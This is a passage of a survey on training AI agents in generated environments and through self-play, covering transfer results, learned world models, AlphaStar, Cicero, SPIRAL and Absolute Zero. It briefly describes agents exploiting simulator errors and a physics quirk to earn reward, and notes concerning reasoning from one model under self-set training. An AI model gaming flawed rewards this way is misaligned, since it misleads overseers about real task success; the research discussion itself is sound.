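Choosing tasks to suit the learner can matter more than adding more tasks of the same kind. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of environments chosen without regard to the model's abilities and environments made to target its current limits. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and it received written advice extracted from attempts in each set. Across four models, advice from the targeted environments gave scores 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points higher than advice from the untargeted ones. The experiment doesn't show that RL would benefit by the same amount, but the result fits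 the arithmetic of group scores, in which tasks far above or below a model's ability are wasted.

Aiming tasks at the edge of a model's ability also adds little to the price of generating them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared a method that does this with simpler methods, and each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At $15 per million tokens, that is at most 43 cents per environment, including the cost of the drafts that failed the checks, about half of the total.

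### Whether the skills carry over

Cheap environments are of limited use if an agent trained in them can do only the tasks it practised. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are a fairly good test, because they trained only in generated environments and then measured performance on three benchmarks made by other people. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all of them:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before | After |
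|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | Calls software tools | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| τ²-bench | Handles customer-service requests | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| MCP-Universe | Uses real online services | 6.7% | 11.2% |

Some of the improvement may come from learning a format rather than a skill. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to MCP, the standard their environments used to connect agents to tools. On BFCLv3, the gain was 26.7 points for tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 points for those that needed the most. One would expect this pattern if training mainly taught the model to call tools correctly and taught it much less about planning a long series of calls. On τ²-bench, however, scores on the hardest tasks rose by 4.5 points.

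The number of environments made a large difference. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in only ten environments got much worse on the benchmarks, probably because it had adapted too closely to them. Training in 100 environments improved results substantially, and training in 526 improved them further. *Agent-World* reports a similar pattern, in which the average score across four kinds of task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as environments were added, though each addition helped less than the last. Its models had imitated 40,000 attempts by a stronger model before RL began, so not all of their ability came from their own experience. On MCP-Mark, a difficult test of using real services, the 8-billion-parameter version still scored only 8.9%, compared with 53.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

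Training in the wrong set of environments can make a model worse at other things. Wang and colleagues tested EnvScaler, a model that another group had trained in 191 generated environments. It scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, higher than their own model, and they suspect that its training tasks resembled those in the benchmark. On BFCLv3 it scored 36.8%, far below the untrained model's 53.8%, a drop that testing only on τ²-bench would have missed.

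Training on varied problems can also improve a model in a subject the problems don't target. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 generated problems of four kinds. The model trained on generated problems did better on mathematics tests, though neither set targeted mathematics. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten tries.

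People in the industry are more cautious about transfer. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents, who said there was proof of some generalization but also "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Both sell environments, and they would sell fewer if training in a handful were enough. But *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a research paper, also warns that agents' performance often collapses when the rules of the environment change. It recommends training in worlds with different rules rather than on more tasks under the same ones.

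Transfer matters less to a company that can buy or build environments for the particular work it wants to automate. Mercor (2026), which supplies experts to AI developers, says that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own test of professional work. At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. A company could afford that for one profession, but the resulting model would be closer to a specialist than to the generally capable AI that Goertzel or Silver and Sutton had in mind.

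Zeng and colleagues got broad gains in professional work without RL. They had a stronger model complete their generated tasks, then trained smaller models to imitate it. One model's Elo rating on the GDPval-AA benchmark rose from 879 to 1565, which means the trained model should win about 98% of comparisons with the original. Better planning and repair of the environments added 81 points in a separate experiment, while switching to a stronger teacher added 235. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it can't count on the same improvement.

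### Three-dimensional worlds and learned simulators

Goertzel wanted his AI to learn in a place with bodies and objects, and DeepMind pursued a version of this idea on a much larger scale. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds with colored objects, ramps and other players. A program generated the landscapes and the games, with goals such as getting near a particular object or keeping it away from an opponent. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

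DeepMind then tested the agents on games they hadn't trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They earned some reward in almost all of the games that a person could solve, often by experimenting until they reached a state that satisfied the goal. This was strong evidence of transfer within XLand. However, all the games combined the same small set of objects and relations, and the agents could not take on tasks outside XLand, such as writing a letter or repairing a calendar program.

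SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, started with far more general knowledge. The agent is built on the company's Gemini language model and trained on people's play in commercial video games. It sees the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It completed more tasks than the first SIMA in games left out of its training, such as the Viking survival game ASKA. It could also practise without further human demonstrations, on tasks that Gemini proposed and scored. Google DeepMind said the agent still struggled with long tasks and precise movements, and remembered only recent events.

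Some of the tests took place in worlds made by Genie 3, a system that Google DeepMind had announced that August. Genie 3 is a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next from what has happened so far and the agent's action. It generates each new image from a written description, the earlier images and the user's movements, whereas an ordinary simulator follows rules that programmers wrote. Researchers can create a new world by describing it in a sentence, but the worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions, and the system handled several independent characters poorly.

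Errors in a learned world model build up because the model bases each prediction partly on the previous one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 37% of 100-step episodes contain no mistake. RL can make this worse because the agent may learn to seek out situations where the simulation is wrong. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that an agent can book a seat on a full flight, the agent earns a reward for doing so, and training makes it try more often.

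Wang and colleagues tested this with software instead of images. They had GPT-5 act as the environment, making up a plausible response each time the agent called a tool. They compared this with environments that had the same tasks and tools but used real code to change a real database. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-5 scored 52.5% on BFCLv3, slightly below the untrained model, while the one trained with real code scored 65.9%. The difference was much smaller on τ²-bench, where the model trained with GPT-5 scored 31.3% and the one trained with real code scored 33.5%. Training with GPT-5 was also slower because it had to generate a response at every step.

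A world model trained to simulate environments may do so better than a general chatbot. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, trained a model called AgentWorld to predict how software environments respond to an agent. The team says that training in these simulated environments can surpass training in real ones, because researchers can add disturbances and invent fictional settings. This is plausible, since real websites rarely fail in the specific ways researchers want an agent to practise handling. But the claim comes from the model's developer and needs independent tests before it can outweigh the results with GPT-5.

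### Whether the right environments are rare

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the training environment might matter more to general intelligence than many forecasts assumed. He distinguished the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would lead ordinary training methods to general intelligence, from the "hard paths" hypothesis, that such environments are rare and most would leave a system with narrow skills. In a suitable environment, a generally intelligent system must perform much better than a specialized one, and training must be able to reach general intelligence through a series of small improvements.

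Ngo took the second hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. People had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but researchers built programs that mastered each of them and could do nothing else. Training rewards a system for doing well on the tasks it gets and does not directly reward an ability to do unrelated ones.

Ngo argued against treating human evolution as evidence that a suitable environment needs no designer. Only beings with general intelligence can ask whether their ancestors' environment was suitable, so they will always find that it was, however unusual. He also imagined giving every animal species as many neurons as humans have, without added weight or energy use, and another hundred million years for its brain to evolve. He expected that most species still wouldn't learn advanced mathematics. Many live too solitary a life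 to benefit from language, and others can't handle complex tools. Human ancestors lived in large groups and had long childhoods, nimble fingers and much to gain from teaching. If general intelligence required several of these conditions together, a designer might have trouble reproducing them.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a lack of environments was not holding researchers back. He argued that mastering Go had never been delayed by the lack of a program that implemented its rules. Researchers already had a standard set of 57 Atari games but no single system that played them all well, so hundreds more games would have made little difference. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, hadn't completed even one pass over its training text. Ngo conceded that the case for a bottleneck at the time was much weaker, but he was thinking of the coming decades. He asked whether researchers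 with 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on.

Gwern was right about 2020, since the advances of the next few years came largely from training bigger models on text that already existed. By 2025, Ngo's question had become practical. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its progress came from later stages of training and more compute for RL. Developers needed tasks to use that compute on, and they began paying large sums for them.

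Besiroglu and colleagues, who sell such tasks, concluded in 2025 that good environments had become the bottleneck. They pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, had used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attributed the difference mainly to their training material. The comparison supports Ngo's view that the training material largely determines how general a system becomes. But it also counts against the idea that useful material is rare, because GPT-3 gained a wide range of skills from ordinary text, without OpenAI having to design a special world for it.

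Newer results on tool use also suggest that variety was more important than any one feature. An online shop that Wang and colleagues generated for 57 cents has none of the special features on Ngo's list, yet training in several hundred such environments improved performance on benchmarks they weren't built for.

These agents, however, started from models trained on human text, so they did not have to develop general abilities from nothing. That text records what people learned in the environment that Ngo thought might be unusual. XLand's agents started without it, and their skills did not extend beyond XLand. The hard paths hypothesis could therefore still be true of systems that learn only from experience, even though developers have avoided the problem by starting with human data.

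## Other agents as a source of harder problems

An agent that has solved every task in its environment has nothing more to learn there. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) calls the difficulty of endlessly supplying new environments the "problem problem". The paper was written at DeepMind when building an environment took about as much work as designing a video game. Programs have since taken over much of that work, but somebody still has to keep making the tasks harder. According to the sixth premise, other agents in the environment can do this instead, so that learning does not stall.

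Leibo and colleagues use a Go board to illustrate how other agents make problems harder. A lone player places black stones on the board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a ring of stones along the edge, and a player who has found it can't improve any further. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The board is the same, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

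### Self-play and autocurricula

In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself. The copy improves along with the agent, so the agent wins about half of its games at every skill level. This suits RL well because a group of eight attempts includes both wins and losses 99% of the time, which gives the agent something to learn from.

Self-play can produce an autocurriculum, a continuing sequence of new learning problems that arises because the other agents are learning too. In an ordinary curriculum, a person or program chooses the sequence. A chess teacher, for example, might start a pupil on endings with three pieces and add more each week, but the lessons stop when the teacher runs out of ideas. In an autocurriculum, nobody has to plan the next lesson, and the agent doesn't need a special reward for trying new things. It does whatever scores best until its opponents learn to beat that,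 and then something else scores better. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

The clearest success of self-play is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The original AlphaGo had learned from 30 million moves by human experts, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and began by playing random moves against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program looked ahead to improve on its suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network on the resulting games, which improved the next round of searches.

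AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. During training it rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that human experts play, and later replaced some with new variations.

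This is strong evidence that an agent can far exceed human skill by learning only from playing itself. But a Go program can simulate the game perfectly, determine the winner with certainty, and use search to find better moves than its network would produce alone. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so two copies of an agent never have a reason to cooperate.

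### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried self-play in a simulated physical world in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. In each later step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

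The agents developed six strategies in turn:

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
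| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building their shelter | Later |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, as the sixth premise predicts, but the pace was very uneven. The hiders needed about 10 million episodes to deal with the ramps, and the seekers then needed about 270 million to get past the locked ramps. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the company hadn't known that its environment allowed some of the strategies.

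Agents could ride boxes only because of a quirk in the simulation, which let them push themselves along without standing on the ground. Baker and colleagues doubted that a seventh stage would follow, and described the range of strategies in this environment as "inherently bounded". Better opponents can push an agent to find every strategy that boxes and ramps allow, but they can't add anything new to the environment. Progress also depended on the training setup. Runs that used too little data for each update never reached the fourth stage, and runs with less varied layouts produced fewer stages.

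Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both agents that started from scratch and agents that had practiced by seeking out unfamiliar situations. One of the other two tasks was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in millions of games, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that had never built one. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network had stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse. An autocurriculum can therefore produce impressive behavior without producing skills that transfer well, even to a closely related task.

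### Going round in circles

An opponent can keep changing without posing harder problems. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by always playing the best reply to its latest version. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. The agent seems to improve because each version beats the one before it, but it will repeat this cycle forever.

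Fictitious play, a method from 1951, replies to the average of all past versions instead. Let r, p and s be the number of times the agent has played rock, paper and scissors so far. Against an opponent who picks moves at random from that record, expected wins minus losses are proportional to

rock: s − p

paper: r − s

scissors: p − r

The agent plays the move with the highest value. If two moves tie, suppose it chooses the one it didn't just play. After opening with rock, it plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The counts of rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 3 after six rounds, 4, 5 and 6 after 15 rounds, and 100, 101 and 102 after 303 rounds. They never differ by more than two, so the share of each move approaches one third.

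At one third each, all three values are zero, so no reply does better than break even. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The first agent's endless cycle also spends a third of its time on each move, but that mixture is right only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock counted double, the cycle would stay the same, while fictitious play would settle at one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, the only mixture that no reply can beat in the altered game.

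In fictitious play, however, only the average settles. The latest version still plays the same move several times in a row and is easy to beat, so a developer has to keep the old versions or train an agent to imitate the mixture. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that avoids this. The researchers added a term to the players' payoffs and gradually reduced it, and the latest version itself then settled in games where a common learning rule had cycled.

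In 2019 DeepMind used a version of fictitious play to train AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build armies and fight with only a partial view of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that ordinary self-play learns quickly but may chase such cycles indefinitely. They therefore trained 12 agents in a league:

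- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and all past players in the league. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently than the rest.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to expose their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

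The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players, because it kept copies of the agents as they changed. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, which means agents trained with the exploiters should win about 84% of games against those trained without them. Vinyals and colleagues also found little sign of cycling. At each point in training, the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones.

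AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human data. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of human players, and during RL it was penalized for straying too far from human play. In a small-scale test, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it. A program that never acts has a rating of zero on this scale, so the agent trained without human data would beat it only about 70% of the time.

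Vinyals and colleagues explain why human data mattered so much. If an agent that fights well with ground units builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so RL discourages building aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. Getting good results from aircraft takes thousands of correct steps, which random trials are very unlikely to produce. Imitating people shows the agent that the strategy exists, and competition can then refine it. The league therefore depended on people for its starting strategies, although it improved greatly on human play.

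The ranking also leaves some doubt about how robust AlphaStar was. It played under anonymous accounts, so people had little chance to study it and look for a strategy that beat it repeatedly.

### Less variety at the top

Even a league that avoids cycles may run out of new strategies to learn from. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that in the games people enjoy, strategies vary little among the weakest players, most among mediocre players and little again among the strongest, so a diagram of variety at each skill level looks like a spinning top. Mediocre players often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Among the strongest players, skill decides most games and style matters less.

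Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine two-player games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most games, they made about a thousand players by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and included some that tried to lose. They then found the mixture of players that no opponent could beat on average, removed its members as the first group, and repeated this with the remaining players until none were left. The size of each group measures the variety at that level of skill. The groups were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends, though there was some variety even among the strongest players of tiny-board Go.

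*JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with cycles most common at middle ratings.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go on a full-size board contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, players use their opening moves to tell each other which strategy they follow. Both then look up in a table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. These strategies are unrealistic, but the proof shows that an agent could keep meeting new opponents without getting any better at Go.

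The same work shows why keeping many opponents helps. The researchers repeatedly replaced the oldest player in a group with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies, but large enough groups reached the best strategies in almost every game. An agent that starts out strong needs fewer opponents, because there are fewer styles of play at its level. This may be another reason imitating people helped AlphaStar.

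The narrow top helps a developer who wants to win a particular game, but it weakens the sixth premise. As agents get better, their opponents become more alike, and the supply of new problems shrinks. The result doesn't show that learning soon ends, because a game like Go is so large that two players with similar styles may still have much to teach each other. Some contests also have a different shape. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the variety keeps growing with skill. Czarnecki and colleagues studied games that people play for fun, and people may choose those games partly because the more skilled player eventually wins. Nobody has shown that markets or scientific rivalry are like chess in this respect.

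### When players share some interests

Most human activities aren't zero-sum, and self-play is less reliable when agents can gain from cooperating. Suppose drivers may choose either side of the road. Copies of one agent that train together might all settle on the left and never crash, but this training won't prepare them for drivers who have settled on the right. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, so an agent can find an equilibrium and still not know what others will do.

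One remedy is to train with a wider range of partners. Gemp and colleagues describe a DeepMind agent that learned Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a diverse set of other agents. It performed well with unfamiliar partners, including people, even though its training used no human data. Agents therefore don't always need people to teach them cooperative tasks, at least in a small kitchen where the partners don't have to talk.

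Agents can also stop improving because they never discover that cooperation would benefit them. Gemp and colleagues report that agents learning independently failed to form useful alliances in simple models of economic competition. When the researchers let pairs of agents make contracts, the agents learned to form alliances and enforce them. But the researchers supplied the contracts, so this success depended partly on designing the environment by hand.

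In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete but also form alliances, and they can negotiate in private and betray one another. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, Meta's program for the game, which combined a language model with planning and RL. Cicero inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, then wrote messages that supported its own plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the average human score and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game.

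Cicero needed human data as well as play. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* discusses the privacy of people whose games and messages the team obtained from webDiplomacy.net. Self-play alone would have been a poor way to learn to negotiate with these people, because copies of one agent can use any code they share and have no reason to make it resemble English.

### The case for a social path

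Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, make the broadest argument for learning from other agents. They think the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating new data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning systems become more capable as they learn from larger and richer datasets.
2. A fixed dataset limits what a system can learn, however large it is.
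3. An agent can make its own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and stops producing anything new.
4. In a large world, an agent is extremely unlikely to hit on complex, useful behavior by chance, so something has to steer its search.
5. Other agents can steer it, because their behavior changes what the agent experiences and which actions pay off.
6. Evolution and human culture have produced innovations that build on earlier ones through interactions of this kind, so artificial agents might do the same.

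The third step fits the lone player on the Go board, and hide-and-seek supports the fifth. The second step is a weaker argument for social learning than it seems. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. But such a model would lack an experiment, and a lone agent with the right equipment could carry one out. Rivals might give it a reason to do so, but they couldn't tell it how light behaves. In Go, by contrast, the rules are known from the start, so playing against others can supply nearly everything an agent needs to learn.

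The sixth step depends on three social mechanisms, each of which has limits that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge.

In collective living, agents affect one another by sharing a place. Competition for food pushes some to look for sources that others have missed, and arms races make both sides better, as when faster cheetahs lead to the evolution of faster prey. Researchers have imitated population pressure by letting successful groups of agents grow until crowding makes their old strategy less effective. But simulations of collective living usually settle into a fixed state or a cycle. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also cite the spinning-top result as evidence that arms races between two opponents eventually produce little that is new.

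Once agents recognize one another as individuals, they can return favors, form alliances, cheat and learn to detect cheats. They can also copy skills. *Social Learning Through Interactions With Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes agents that learned to find their way by following an expert. Simple imitators did badly once the expert left. Another agent learned to remember the route after researchers gave it a memory, made it pay attention to the expert, varied the surroundings and removed the expert partway through. Copying can spread a skill quickly, but it only passes on what somebody already knows. It may even discourage invention if inventing takes a lot of effort.

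The last mechanism is the major transition, in which individuals join to form a larger unit that evolution can act on, as when cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. The larger unit can reward its members for cooperating and divide the work among them, but the members tend to become simpler and more specialized, which limits what they can invent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human culture as an exception. Language lets people pool what they learn over many generations without giving up their general abilities, and people can move between groups.

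Leibo and colleagues asked whether autocurricula would produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answered "Perhaps not." They suggested that people escaped the cycles that trap other animals because human culture has an exceptionally long memory. AlphaStar's league solved a similar problem on a small scale by keeping its old players as opponents.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that today's multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", or innovation that keeps building on itself. They propose combining all three mechanisms but didn't test the combination. Hillier and colleagues likewise found that individual techniques for social learning had worked well, but that researchers had done little to combine them. Human history shows that social learning can go very far, but it is a single case, and it isn't clear from it how much of that history a developer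 would have to reproduce.

A newer experiment covers a small part of this program. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, wanted agents to have more varied relationships than teammate or opponent. They gave each agent six artificial genes and had it play the prisoner's dilemma with the others. In this game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A selfish player never cooperates, because refusing always saves c. Rosseau and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

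own payoff + h × the other player's payoff

where h is the share of genes the two agents have in common. Cooperating now pays if hb > c. For two agents that share four of their six genes, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost.

Each of the 64 agents had a different combination of genes, covering every possible combination, and learned separately how to treat every other agent. The agents cooperated with close enough relatives and refused to cooperate with the rest, as the formula predicts. With the ordinary selfish reward, none cooperated. The new reward also allows relationships that fixed teams can't represent. An agent can share half its genes with a second agent and the other half with a third, and cooperate with both while those two remain hostile to each other.

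Rosseau and colleagues expect that a larger world, with scarce resources and a changing population, would set off an arms race of ever better strategies. Their experiment had neither feature, and its payoffs and genes stayed the same, so the agents had nothing more to learn once they had learned whom to help.

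## Training language models with and against one another

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents transferred little of their skill, even to closely related tasks. Language models start with far broader abilities, so playing a game might also improve their other skills. If a model became better at algebra by playing poker against itself, that would support the seventh premise, that what an agent learns improves its performance on other tasks.

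People use the word "multi-agent" for three things. First, several models can work together at run time, for example one writing a program and another reviewing it. Their parameters stay fixed, so they are no better at the job afterwards. Second, a developer can save a record of this work and train a model to imitate it, which is a use of synthetic data. Third, in multi-agent training, the agents interact and training changes at least one of them according to the result. Only multi-agent training can produce an autocurriculum, which requires the other agents to keep changing.

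### Three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained language models on three short text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card, puts in a chip and may bet one more. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources. The winner of each game scores 1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0.

As in other self-play, one model plays both sides. Its prompt specifies which player it is, and it writes out its reasoning before each move. After the game, training makes what it wrote as the winner more likely and what it wrote as the loser less likely.

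Training one model on both sides causes a problem when one side has an advantage. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe scores 0.3 on average and the other player scores −0.3. The two scores in a game always add up to zero, so subtracting their joint average changes nothing, and training rewards the model for having moved first. SPIRAL's solution, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a separate running average b for each role in each game:

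b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

R is the player's score, and A replaces it in the update. In the example, a win counts as about 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, and a loss counts as about −1.3 and −0.7, respectively. Neither role has an advantage on average.

This correction was essential because without it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

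Liu and colleagues then gave the models six mathematics tests and two tests of science and general knowledge. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 winning games, which the larger Qwen3-32B had produced by playing itself. The average scores were:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
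| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Every model improved, although none of the games contained a mathematics problem. All five models also did better on average after playing than after imitating records of a stronger player, so interaction added something that the records didn't supply.

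The models may not have needed a growing supply of harder problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, which was about nine-tenths of the gain from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very few possible situations, so a good opponent soon runs out of new ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play worked because the opponent kept improving. A model that played against random moves collapsed. Models that played against a fixed opponent, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved for a while and then levelled off. But the model trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16, so the fixed opponent may have been too strong at the start. The self-play model won 50% to 52% of its games against a recent copy of itself throughout training, but a model that cycled through strategies without improving overall could do the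 same.

To explain the transfer, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The model may have learned these habits in the games and then used them in mathematics, but the results would also fit if training had made it more likely to write out reasoning it could already do.

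Results on Pig Dice, a game in which players roll a die and decide when to stop, support the second explanation. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%, the same share as Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Tic-tac-toe has no dice, so the base model had probably been losing because it failed to produce valid moves. But when models that had each trained on a different game played one another, the poker model won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games, which suggests that it had also learned something about chance.

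### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

A win doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it would be useful anywhere else. A poker player might fold because "the opponent bet, which usually means strength", or might list the possible cards and calculate the expected value of each choice. SPIRAL rewards both equally if they win. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to correct this by changing the advantage to

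A_new = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 assigns both φ and ψ. The φ score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning uses general concepts, a reusable structure and general principles. The ψ score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent during a game.

After training on the same three games, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 20% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 10%. On AMC-23, an easier competition, its score rose from 50% to 60%, compared with 45% when Feng and colleagues trained it with SPIRAL. Their method also beat SPIRAL on an instruction-tuned version of the model.

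These differences are small in absolute terms. The AIME has 30 problems, so the improvement from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. The SPIRAL run also looks unusually weak, since Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% on AMC-23, slightly more than Stratagem's 60%. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours of training, while the original experiment with this model used about 200, on faster chips. Stratagem may therefore improve a model more in a short training run without reaching a higher final score.

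The formula also penalizes careful abstract reasoning in full when a game is lost, but may barely penalize a crude rule of thumb, because a high φ makes the penalty larger when A is negative. The separate bonus for ψ only partly offsets this.

GPT-4's scores were not arbitrary, since scores from Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with them, and human judges rated Stratagem's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's (4.06 against 3.24 on a scale of 1 to 5). But the method no longer relies on play alone, because it uses a stronger model, trained on human text, to judge which reasoning looks transferable.

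### One copy sets problems, another solves them

Models can also learn from each other without playing a game. One copy of a model sets problems and another solves them, and the problems get harder as the solver improves. The method is usually meant to replace human-written problems, so it needs a way to find the right answers.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the programming language Python to create and check problems for a language model. Suppose the model writes a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up the rest, along with the input [2, 2, 5]. Python runs the program and returns 7. The model can then be asked to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program return 7, or write a program that matches several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer in each case, so the second problem would also accept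 [7].

The same model sets and solves the problems. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the model's attempts that solve it, but the reward is zero if all or none of them do. For a problem solved once in eight attempts, the reward is 0.875. Zhao and colleagues started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all the training problems were about code. The average gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. However, when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, it sometimes wrote reasoning that they found concerning, and they called for more work on the safety of this kind of training.

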